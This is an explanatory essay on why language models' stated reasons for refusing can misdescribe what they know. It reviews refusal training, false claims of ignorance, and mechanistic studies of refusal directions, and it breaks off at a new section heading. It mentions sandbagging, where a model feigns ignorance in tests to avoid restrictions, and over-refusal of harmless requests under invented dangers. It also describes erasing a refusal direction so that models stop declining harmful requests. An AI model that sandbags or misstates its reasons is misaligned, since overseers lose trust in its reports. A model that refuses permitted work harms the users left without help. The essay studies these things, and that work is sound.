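# Why a language model's explanation of its refusal may not show what it knows

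## How models come to refuse, and the different reasons an answer can be missing

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and answer most, but not all, of what people ask. A refusal is any response that declines to give what the user asked for. Its stated reason is the explanation it gives, which may be that the model does not know, cannot do the task, or should not help. The stated reason may be unrelated to why the answer is missing.

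Suppose a user asks a chatbot who was mayor of a small Danish town in 1987, and it replies, "I don't have that information." The user would see this same reply in several different situations. The name may never have appeared in the model's training text, or it may have appeared and been erased by later training. The model may produce the right name six times in ten, but have been trained to decline unless it is more confident than that. It may know the name reliably but decline because its training discouraged answers about private individuals. It may have a working search tool, but also a habit from training of denying that it can look anything up. The company running the website may have instructed it to discuss only garden furniture. Or the model may be undergoing a test and withhold the name because a good score would lead its developers to restrict it.

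### How training produces refusals

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text from web pages, books and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. Over many adjustments, the weights come to encode a great many facts without anyone entering them one by one, because encoding a fact such as Germany's capital helps the model predict the end of "The capital of Germany is". The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may go on with a list of further questions.

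Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (*Cannot or Should Not?*, 2024) point out that models learn to refuse at this stage. Post-training usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations, each a request with a good response, and the algorithm makes the words of that response more probable. To teach refusal, developers include examples in which the response declines the request. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Refusal Tokens*, 2024) used about 10,000 of these in five categories, ranging from unsafe requests to incomplete questions and tasks the model has no means of doing. To teach the model to refuse questions about events after its training text ends, they also had a language model write questions from news articles published after that date.

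Far fewer examples can be enough to teach a model to refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. In one version, the safety examples opened with a stock refusal and then explained it; in the other, they gave only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with only 2% of one standard set of harmful requests after either kind of training. On a second set, dropping the stock phrase raised compliance from 2% to 6%. The phrase made a larger difference on harmless questions that contain alarming words. The model properly answered 39% of one such set when trained with the phrase and 71% when trained without it. For example, when asked how to blow up a balloon, the first version declined to give information that could cause harm, while the second explained how to inflate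 one.

Both versions came from the same base model, so it is unlikely that only one had the necessary knowledge. Kim and Kim attribute the refusal, which cited a danger that did not exist, to a learned association between the stock phrase and the wording of dangerous requests.

The second step is reinforcement learning. Here the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and the algorithm makes highly rated responses more probable. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI researchers taught refusals this way. The total reward for a completion *c* to a prompt *p* was

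R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

R_rm is the score from a reward model, a second network trained on human rankings of responses. Each φᵢ is a feature of the response. Most features are a grader model's estimate of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it passes judgment on the user." The weights wᵢ set how much each feature counts. For requests that called for a flat refusal, the ideal response was a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply.

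Reward can also teach a model refusals that nobody wanted. In the human-ranked data that Mu and colleagues collected for comparison, only a third of the requests that deserved an answer came with a refusal marked as a bad response, so refusals marked good outnumbered refusals marked bad by three to one. Although the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set, this imbalance was enough to cause over-refusal on all kinds of prompts. The researchers corrected it by adding refusals from a handwritten list of about 50 as bad examples. The imbalance was the true reason the faulty model declined harmless requests, but a stock refusal would not include that reason.

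### What it means for a model to know something

To tell the mayor's seven histories apart, we need a definition of knowledge. A workable one is that a model knows a fact if it can produce or use that fact under some fair condition, whether or not that is the default condition. Fair conditions include rephrasing the question, asking it in another language, and giving the model room to reason before it answers. It is unfair to use a prompt that contains the answer or enough information for any attentive reader to work it out. Retraining the model on the fact itself is also unfair, because that would teach it the fact.

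Researchers have used stricter and looser tests of whether a model knows a fact. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) traces one popular test to work from 2019. Under this test, a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But models can complete one sentence correctly and fail on another that means the same. A stricter test might require a model to get every paraphrase right. It might also require the model to get the consequences right, so that it cannot know which club Lionel Messi plays for unless it knows which city he lives in. A survey in the same paper found that philosophers and computer scientists prefer different definitions of knowledge.

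The most useful formal treatment for present purposes comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, who separate storing a fact from having it on call. They put each question *q* to a model eight times and compute the share of correct answers among those that a grader could mark right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one question that recreates the setting in which the fact first appeared. Such a question is either a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer, which the model must continue, or the same passage ending in a direct question. To *know* a fact, a model must meet the stricter requirement that g(q) > 0.5 for all four plain questions, two asked in the direction of the original text and two in reverse.

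GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both released in 2025, encoded 95–98% of 2,150 Wikipedia facts but could not recall 25–33% without a reasoning step. Wikipedia is probably the most favorable source for such a test, since developers are likely to prioritize it in pretraining, and the models would surely encode less of more obscure material. The failures were also mostly wrong answers, because non-attempts were rare and were excluded from the score. Even so, the results show that a wrong answer given without reasoning is weak evidence that a model does not encode the fact. A model that had learned to decline instead of guessing could answer "I don't know" to questions about many facts that it encodes.

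The definition above is closer to "encodes" than to the stricter "knows". The looser sense suits refusals because if one fair prompt brings out the mayor's name, then "I don't have that information" was false, no matter how many other prompts fail.

*Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which models encode a correct answer perfectly by an internal measure but almost never generate it, even when researchers sample a large number of responses. Whether this counts as knowledge depends on whether the stored information affects what the model does. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies the philosophical notion of tacit knowledge, under which a neural network that contains no explicit rules can still have knowledge if an internal structure causes and explains its behaviour. On that view, information that an instrument can detect but that plays no part in the model's behaviour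 does not count as tacit knowledge.

Ability is the same idea applied to tasks, so a model can multiply or translate if it succeeds under some fair condition. Ability sometimes also depends on equipment, such as a search tool for a chatbot. Willingness is separate from ability, and for a model it means the probability that the model shows its knowledge or ability in a given setting. The word does not imply that the model has a wish.

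Jain and colleagues trained a model to put a special marker in front of every refusal and a different one in front of every answer. Users could then adjust how readily the model refused, without changing its weights, by setting a threshold that the probability of the refusal marker had to exceed before the model would begin a refusal. In one example, the model is asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". At a low threshold it corrects the question, saying that H.G. Wells wrote the book in 1897. At a high threshold it replies that Orwell wrote it in 1952, which shows that a confident answer can leave out the correct fact as easily as a refusal can.

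### Seven causes of a missing answer

Ignorance means the model lacks the knowledge or ability, because it never learned it or has lost it. Suppression means the model has the knowledge or ability, but training has made the model unlikely to show it. An answer can also be missing for other reasons.

| Cause | Example | Does the model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| It never learned the fact | A user asks about a council meeting that nobody ever wrote up | No (ignorance) |
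| It learned the fact and later lost it | After pretraining the model could recite a minor poem; after further training on other material no prompt brings it back | No (ignorance) |
| It has the fact, too uncertainly to state | The model gets the year of a battle right in six tries out of ten, and training taught it to decline when unsure | Partly |
| It has the fact, and training taught it not to say so | A model declines a question about a politically sensitive event, then lets the true facts slip in another reply | Yes (suppression) |
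| It can do the task, and training taught it to deny this | A model replies that it cannot multiply two six-digit numbers, and multiplies them correctly when the user insists | Yes (suppression) |
| An instruction or an outside filter blocks the answer | A library's chatbot has orders not to print whole books; or a filter returns an error before the user sees any reply | Often; the obstacle lies outside the weights |
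| It withholds the answer strategically | In a test of dangerous knowledge the model pleads ignorance, because a high score would bring restrictions | Yes |

The fourth cause occurs in language models from Chinese companies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that the Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families often refuse questions on sensitive Chinese politics and history, answer them falsely, or leave out the key facts. Yet some of their responses contain the true information. These responses are better evidence of what the models know than refusals are, because a model cannot consistently give correct details it never learned.

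When an outside filter blocks a request, the user may mistake the block for the model's own reply, but it gives no information about the model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and 2% of the attempts returned an error indicating that a safety filter had stopped the request.

Suppression and strategic withholding, which researchers call sandbagging, look identical in a single reply but should differ across situations. A model trained to decline a topic should do so whenever it comes up, while a model that is sandbagging should answer or decline depending on the stakes. For example, it might answer a question in casual use but claim not to know the answer during a test.

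The causes can also combine. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a text-only model for an obscene picture. The model cannot draw it, and would have to decline even if it could. Their classification has 16 categories under two headings, things a model *cannot* do and things it *should not* do. It sorts refusals by the reason that the request and reply suggest, while the table sorts them by cause, so the same refusal can fall under "cannot" in their classification and under suppression in the table.

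### Why one sentence can serve for all of them

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the words in its training examples, whether or not they are true of the model. Reinforcement learning adds a grader, but it usually judges from the response alone. For example, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a grading prompt that gives the grader the final answer without the private reasoning behind it, and counts an open refusal of a harmful request as good help even if it is brief and explains nothing. Such a grader can reward a suitable tone or length, but it cannot reward a true account of why the model refused.

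Ordinary English adds to the confusion because "can't" covers both incapacity and prohibition. A shopkeeper who "can't" sell cigarettes to a child is able to but not allowed to. The reward designed by Mu and colleagues contains this ambiguity. Its example of a "statement of inability to comply" is "I can't help with that", but it is meant for requests the model should decline on principle. In von Recum and colleagues' guide for annotators, "Sorry, I can't help with that" is the sample reply to requests for song lyrics, a dangerous virus and an erotic story, and to a library user who asks for the full text of a book.

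Human readers cannot reliably tell from such replies why the model refused. In one study, four annotators each classified 501 refusals from public training data. All four agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, and in about 10% they used four or more categories between them. Everyday refusals are probably easier to classify, because the researchers picked these for variety and some of the source data was poor. But the researchers also attribute the disagreement to the many replies that give no reason, where annotators have to infer one from the request.

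Many of the published lists of stock phrases of ignorance come from research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. TOFU, a common benchmark, consists of questions and answers about authors who do not exist. Researchers first fine-tune a model until it has learned the invented biographies, and some methods then train it to answer questions about them with phrases of ignorance. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) includes "That hasn't been included in my training data" in its list, which is false for a model that has just learned the biographies in training. The same short list includes "This subject isn't in line with our discussion guidelines", so a model may learn to use claims of ignorance and appeals to policy interchangeably in reply to the same questions.

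*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a pool of 100 such phrases. The training procedure draws from it at random so that the model does not fix on one, which means that each question is paired with an excuse by chance. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prints two lists of refusals. The first includes the exact sentence "I don't have that information", and the second refuses the same kind of question on grounds of copyright, privacy or policy. The paper also shows replies to a question about the professions of an invented author's parents, where no real person's privacy was at stake. The original model answered in full (an estate agent and a doctor). After one treatment the model replied "I'm not sure", after another "I don't know", and after the paper's own method it replied that handling the question would violate established safeguards.

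Training can also shape the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so that reasoning may not reveal what the model knows. *R-TOFU* (2025) compares ways of making a reasoning model forget. The variant with the best overall score taught the model to write coherent reasoning that plausibly ends in uncertainty. It scored 0.60 on average, against 0.48 for a variant that used a flat "I don't know" as the reasoning.

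It is uncertain how far these findings apply to commercial chatbots. The lists come from experiments on open models in which the researchers either intended to produce false claims of ignorance or accepted them, and the large developers publish little of their own refusal data. The style of refusals has also changed. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals of harmful requests, but that by early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4%. This drop is much more plausibly due to a change in training than to a change in the models' reasons to apologise.

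### Three hard cases

Suppose the chatbot names the Danish mayor when asked in Danish, but replies in English that it has no such information. By the definition above, it knows the name, since asking in Danish is a fair test. This doesn't tell us why the English answer is missing. Perhaps the name occurred only in Danish text, and the model can't recall it when asked in English. That would fit a pattern in Calderon and colleagues' results, where recall worsened as questions departed from the form in which the fact appeared in training, though they varied phrasing and direction, not language. Or perhaps the refusal training was in English and did not affect answers in Danish. The pool of 100 phrases was translated into each language in the experiments, but a less thorough developer might not do this. Only in the second case is the English reply an example of suppression.

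Half-learned facts come in two sorts. A model can recall the first sort in only one direction. For example, it can tell you that the band Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk club, but it fails when you ask which famous band played its first concert there. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they only had to pick it from a list. Recognizing the answer uses the fact, so this still counts as knowledge, though of a weak kind, and the question has to be repeated to rule out a lucky guess among four options.

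When a model is trained to say it doesn't know, the line between knowing and not knowing is partly the developer's choice. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes a training set in which every question the model "does not know" receives one fixed reply, beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". The standard threshold was a confidence of 1.0. Anything less counted as not knowing, so questions the model could often answer correctly were grouped with questions it could never answer. This is a defensible way to reduce false statements, but the fixed reply misdescribes what the model knows for many of the questions in that group. "I'm not sure enough to say" would have been more accurate for those.

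Some knowledge appears only when a model has room to reason. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested models whose reasoning a user can switch on and off without changing the weights, mostly on simple factual questions that need no working out. The researchers drew up to 100 answers per question and checked whether any was right. With reasoning on, every model produced a right answer to more of the questions in every set, and in some cases to nearly twice as many. Part of the gain did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its single-answer accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. This filler contains no hints, so the model must already have had the knowledge behind the extra right answers. Most of the rest of the gain came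 from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning.

A model that answers correctly after reasoning may have worked the answer out afresh, or guessed well, without ever having stored it. Calderon and colleagues therefore bar reasoning from their test of encoding, and they count separately the facts that a model got right only by reasoning and showed no sign of having encoded. Such facts were uncommon. Among facts that a model did encode but could not directly recall, reasoning recovered 40–65%.

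These recall failures fit none of the seven rows. The fact is in the weights and no training has taught the model to hide it, but the model still does not produce it. This matters for interpreting the results of elicitation, which means methods of getting a model to show what it does not show by default. If rephrasing the question or letting the model reason produces the mayor's name, the model was wrong to say it didn't know, but it may have just failed to retrieve the name the first time. Calling the refusal suppression also requires evidence that training made the answer less likely than it would otherwise have been.

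## What happens inside a model when it refuses

The wording of a refusal is a poor guide to its cause, but the model's computation may be a better one. Researchers can record this computation in full for open models, whose weights anyone can download. They have compared the computation that precedes a refusal with the computation that precedes an answer, and in some experiments they have altered the computation to see whether the reply changes.

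A model processes text in layers. Each token enters as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to these numbers, partly using information from earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations. In the small open models that most of this research uses, the list has about 4,000 entries and passes through roughly 30 to 40 layers. The last layer's output determines the probability of each possible next token.

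A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change, such as raising one number a little and lowering another a lot. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions. To compare two directions *a* and *b*, researchers use their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with many dimensions, two directions picked at random nearly always score close to 0.

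### A direction for refusing and a direction for harm

The best-known result in this field dates from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave 13 open chat models 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. They averaged the activations over each group and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They calculated this difference at every layer for each formatting token between the user's request and the reply, and kept the one that affected refusals most. Erasing that single direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

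Google's Gemma 7B normally lists three benefits of yoga when asked. In one of those induced refusals, it received the same request with the direction added, and replied that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The set of numbers that the researchers had added caused the refusal, but the model gave a reason that a reader might take for ordinary overcaution.

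The direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could represent both harm and refusal. If adding it made the model represent yoga as dangerous, the reason given in the reply would at least match the model's internal state.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three small models represented whether a request was harmful separately from whether they would refuse it. They read the models' activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last formatting token before the reply. At the first position, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, mainly by whether the model was about to refuse. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused were grouped with other harmless requests at the first position and with refused requests at the second. So a model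 that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, citing danger, may have represented the question as harmless a few tokens earlier.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated a separate direction for harm. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, whereas the activations for refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction. To check that the two directions do different things, the researchers asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

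This test has a weakness. "No" is itself a refusing word, so pushing the model toward refusal would make that answer more likely whatever the model's assessment of harm. The grouping of the wrongly refused requests doesn't have this problem. Together the two results make it doubtful that the yoga refusal reflected an internal assessment of danger, although Zhao and colleagues did not test Gemma.

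### The default "can't answer" circuit

Both of those studies concern safety refusals. When a model says it doesn't know something, the response sometimes seems to come from a different mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", components that each tend to become active for a recognizable concept. They traced how these features promote or inhibit one another on a given prompt, then checked the result by suppressing the same features in the original model.

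They found that declining is the default. One group of features promotes a reply that the model can't answer, and these features stay active unless something inhibits them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which inhibit the first group and let the model answer. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, calls this default counter-intuitive, since one might expect a text predictor to answer by default.

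The circuit can also misfire. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, is familiar enough to switch off the default even when the model lacks the fact in question. The model may then invent an answer.

The circuit detects whether a name is familiar, which is only loosely related to whether the model has the fact. The model could therefore also err by declining to answer when it does have the fact. Suppose a model encodes the name of the Danish mayor, but the town's name is too rare to activate the "known" features. The default would stay on, and the model would reply that it doesn't have the information. That reply would be false, even though no rule against naming the mayor was involved.

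Nobody knows how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their tools gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, but don't guarantee that those mechanisms are general. Research on another model offers some support. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in that small Google model and confirmed by intervention that they affect its behaviour, though only in English. The post extends the work to other languages. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its familiarity features still worked on this wrong answer.

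### Comparing "I don't know" with "I shouldn't"

If safety refusals depend on one direction and some statements of ignorance depend on a default circuit, the two might be separate processes that produce similar sentences. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Earlier work could not compare the two fairly because the usual test questions about missing knowledge differ from the usual harmful requests in topic, wording and style.

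To solve this, they wrote questions in matched sets of four. The first question in a set has no answer because its subject doesn't exist or nobody could verify it, for example how to find the phone number of Zane Carter, a character from The Lost City. The second is nearly the same question about a real target that the model should protect, such as a resident of the user's apartment building. The other two are controls, each made by changing one of the first two just enough to make it answerable. For example, a control could be how to find the phone number of a public office.

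A language model generated 600 candidate pairs, each with an unanswerable question and an unsafe one. After several rounds of filtering, the researchers kept a pair and its two control questions only if all six of their models refused both questions in the pair and answered both controls. That left 213 sets in 20 categories. The filtering makes the comparison cleaner, but it also limits the results to clear-cut refusals, so they provide little evidence about borderline ones.

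The six models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a version of each that the researchers had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They added these versions because developers usually teach the two kinds at different stages, from data they often don't disclose, so a difference inside an ordinary model might only reflect its training history. Llama refused 75% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones when it was trained on safety refusals before knowledge refusals. It refused 15% when the order was reversed, and the main experiments use the reversed order.

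For each layer, Son and colleagues calculated two refusal directions from the activations *h* at the last token before the reply:

d_K = mean[h(unanswerable question) − h(its control)]

d_S = mean[h(unsafe question) − h(its control)]

Because each question resembles its control, the subtraction removes most of the effect of topic and wording. The cosine similarity of d_K and d_S rose through the early layers, peaked between a quarter and halfway through the model, and stayed high after that. The peak was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, reached 0.78 and 0.72.

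The two kinds of refusal therefore have a good deal in common, but some of the supporting figures can be calculated from the cosine between their directions, so they aren't separate evidence. The researchers scaled each direction to length 1 and split it into a shared part, along the line midway between the two directions, and a remainder specific to its type. The shared part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the remainder 0.32–0.39. If the cosine is *c*, the shared part has a length of √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even when the two directions are at right angles.

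Some of the overlap may also come from the controls. The instructions for writing them favored public institutions on both sides, so both subtractions could reflect the difference between an obscure or private target and a public one. Another analysis in the paper suggests that the controls don't explain all of the overlap. In the last layer, the shared direction makes the words "sorry" and "regret" more probable and "yes" and "sure" less probable.

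The overlap is also stronger in one direction. Son and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. A probe trained to tell unsafe questions from their controls could also tell unanswerable questions from theirs, with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. A probe trained on the unanswerable questions reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on the unsafe ones, where guessing would score 0.50. The gap appeared in all six models, in the two newer ones, under the reverse order of training, and in a second set of 125 examples that the researchers tested on one model.

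Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more heavily on the shared part. A simpler possibility is that the probes learned to spot invented names, which are an easy cue. They would then do very well on unanswerable questions (they scored about 0.95) but learn little that applies to a question about a real neighbor.

### How late the ground appears

The most important result for stated reasons is that knowledge and safety refusals separate late in the model. Son and colleagues took the part of d_K specific to knowledge refusals in the last layer and measured how far each kind of refusal lay along it in every layer. Both stayed near zero through most of the model, then moved sharply apart in the final layers. At that point the difference between the two directions favored words such as "presently" on the knowledge side and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. In the researchers'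 account, which they call "commit-then-specify", a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later layers specify whether the reason is a gap in knowledge or a rule.

The evidence for the late split is stronger than the evidence for the early commitment. A reference taken from the last layer will tend to match late layers best, but the researchers repeated the analysis with references from a range of earlier layers and the split was still concentrated near the end. However, they measured the split in raw units, which would exaggerate a late split because activations usually grow from layer to layer. The evidence for the commitment is that the two directions are most alike in the first half of the model. This doesn't show that the refusal is irreversible by then.

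The model's activations already differ between the two kinds of refusal in the early layers, since the lopsided transfer between probes was present there. A difference that favors different words appears only later.

Son and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect replies. Adding either one to questions the models had been answering generally made refusals more frequent. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and weak in Gemma. Adding only the type-specific part changed the stated reason, with the knowledge part shifting the reply toward missing information and the safety part shifting it toward safety. The paper illustrates this with only one matched pair of questions, so it is unclear how reliably it works.

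In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three small models, including refusals of requests that are beyond the model's abilities, are incomplete, or treat the model as a human being. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety and policy refusals formed a separate cluster from those for missing abilities and unclear requests.

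The researchers added each direction in turn while the models answered a set of test prompts, exactly half of which they normally refused. Nearly every direction pushed the refusal rate close to 100% for both harmless and harmful prompts. The effects were similar partly because a strong enough push will make a model refuse almost anything. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen refusing about half of the prompts, as before.

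The refusals differed more in content. Adding the direction taken from requests that humanize the model produced replies stressing that it isn't human. The direction from unsupported requests produced replies about impossibility, and some of the safety directions produced replies about harm and illegality. In these experiments, the model could give different reasons for refusing the same prompt, depending on which direction the researchers had added.

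The model's stated reasons were wrong about the prompts, many of which were neither impossible nor illegal. But the reasons did depend on the model's internal state, because changing the activations in a particular way changed the reason in a matching way. If this is also true when nobody changes the activations, a stated reason carries some information about the state that produced it.

Removing directions gave less clear-cut results. When Joad and colleagues erased the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30–50% of the prompts in the non-safety categories, so those refusals must have relied partly on something else. On a mixed pool of prompts, most directions built from a single type removed few refusals, while a direction built from all 11 types removed 70–87% of them. This fits Son and colleagues' account of a large shared component with smaller specific ones.

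### Before the first word

In these results, "late" means in a later layer within a single step of computation. Son and colleagues read the activations at the last token before the reply, so the shared part and the type-specific part are both present before the model has written anything. This counts against the simplest version of the argument that refusal explanations are confabulated, in which the model refuses first and only then comes up with a reason.

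The model often states its reason for refusing several tokens into the reply, after an opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", and it runs through all its layers again for each of those tokens. By then the opening is part of the text the model is continuing, so a suitable reason is likely to follow whatever caused the refusal. The type-specific signal may guide that reason, or the model may work one out from the request and the apology. Gemma's warning about yoga shows that a fitting reason can appear even when nothing in the request justified refusing.

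The matched sets also include no questions about facts that a model has learned but been trained to withhold, the case that matters most for distinguishing suppression from ignorance. Their knowledge questions are all about subjects that don't exist or that nobody could verify. When a model falsely responds "I don't have that information", its last layers might carry the signal for missing knowledge, because it was trained to produce those words, or the signal for a rule, because the training amounts to a rule. Son and colleagues' results are compatible with either possibility.

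### Recognizing an impossible task without refusing it

A finding from a month earlier seems to contradict Son and colleagues' paper. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied tasks that have no valid answer because they break a formal rule. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Another asks for the result of (1).startswith("1") in the programming language Python, which produces an error because numbers don't have that operation. Models often answer anyway, for example with 0 for the first and True for the second.

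Du and Hu tested whether the models fail to register that a task is impossible or register it without acting on it. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, they compared activations for impossible mathematics and programming tasks with activations for closely matched possible ones. They filtered out the main ways in which possible tasks differ from one another, then took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. The resulting direction correctly ranked pairs of one impossible and one possible task 94% of the time on average. Base models already had this signal, with about 98% of mathematics pairs ranked correctly, so post-training did not create it.

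This recognition direction was nearly at right angles to the models' safety-refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087 and no value above 0.13. In Mistral-7B, adding the recognition direction on possible tasks or subtracting it on impossible ones changed whether the reply treated the task as invalid in 33 to 44 percentage points more cases than a random direction did. The effects were less even in other models, and in Qwen3-14B neither adding nor subtracting it worked reliably on mathematics. Du and Hu conclude that the models have a usable signal that no answer exists, and that the mechanism for safety refusals doesn't use it.

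A similarity of 0.09 is far below Son and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.79, but the two figures measure different things. Son and colleagues compare two kinds of refusal, using only questions that every model refused. Du and Hu compare recognizing a problem with refusing, on tasks that models almost never refuse. They checked 50 impossible tasks for each model and subject and found no plain refusals. A direction that tracks a property of the question need not resemble one that tracks whether the model will decline.

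The filtering step also lowers Du and Hu's figure. Without it, the average similarity rises to 0.24, and in one case it reaches 0.78, which is within Son and colleagues' range. Du and Hu attribute most of this extra overlap to topic, format and sentence structure, which the filter was meant to remove.

Du and Hu built another direction by contrasting replies that showed awareness of the problem with replies that answered regardless. It had a similarity of 0.40 with the recognition direction, but only 0.08 with safety refusal. This comes closer to a real disagreement with Son and colleagues, because at least one way of not giving an answer seems to bypass the shared mechanism they describe. However, telling a user that a cotangent is undefined is closer to giving a correct answer than to refusing, and it doesn't require an apology or an "I can't". The two results are compatible if a model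 uses the shared mechanism to decline but can point out an error without it. Running both methods on the same questions would test this explanation.

Du and Hu found that a model can have a clear internal signal that a task is impossible and still attempt it. An attempt is therefore only weak evidence that the model detected no obstacle. The signal may also play no part when a model does say "I can't", so those words are weaker evidence that the model detected an impossible task than users might assume.

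### Reasoning models

In most of these experiments, the model replies directly after the request, so whatever determines whether it refuses must happen before the first word. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which may run to many paragraphs, and the outcome could change at any point in it.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the chain of thought affects refusal in four open models, using 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five separate chains of thought per prompt and five final replies per chain. A grader scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If a refusal were settled before the reasoning began, the scores should not depend on which chain the model wrote. To test this, the researchers compared the spread of scores across all replies to a prompt with the spread across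 replies that followed the same chain.

| Model | Average spread (standard deviation), same prompt | Average spread, same prompt and same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning fixed made the outcome much more predictable in every model. Part of the drop in variation is a statistical effect, since five scores usually vary less than twenty-five, but this can't explain the results for the most striking prompts. For one of them, three chains of thought led to refusal in all ten further replies sampled from each, and two other chains led to full compliance in all ten. The low figures in the first column also show that many prompts get much the same outcome every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that such refusals weren't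 necessarily settled in advance, because different chains of thought may all lead to the same outcome.

To find which parts of the reasoning determine the outcome, the researchers took prompts on which the reasoning clearly made the difference, cut the chains of thought off after each sentence, and let the model continue from there. In the distilled Llama model, which had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence was often enough to determine the outcome. On one request about fraud, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the other model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome developed more gradually over the whole text. GPT-OSS-20B differs from the distilled Llama model in both size and training, so it isn't certain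 which accounts for the contrast.

The earlier findings about directions only partly apply to reasoning models. Erasing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in Arditi and colleagues' experiments, and it typically reduced their performance on ordinary reasoning tests by 5–30%.

A reasoning model can thus write down a reason for refusing before it refuses, and what it writes can affect whether it refuses. This doesn't show that the reason itself has that effect. In the distilled Llama model, a small change in the wording of the first sentence could reverse the outcome, even though that sentence came before any discussion of reasons for or against complying. GPT-OSS-20B is a more promising case, because OpenAI trained it to recall and apply safety policies while it reasons. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave it a request about making illegal drugs,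 it classed the request in its reasoning as help with wrongdoing, cited the policy against this, and concluded that it had to refuse. Its reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", didn't mention the policy.

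## Confabulation, and the argument that refusal explanations are an example of it

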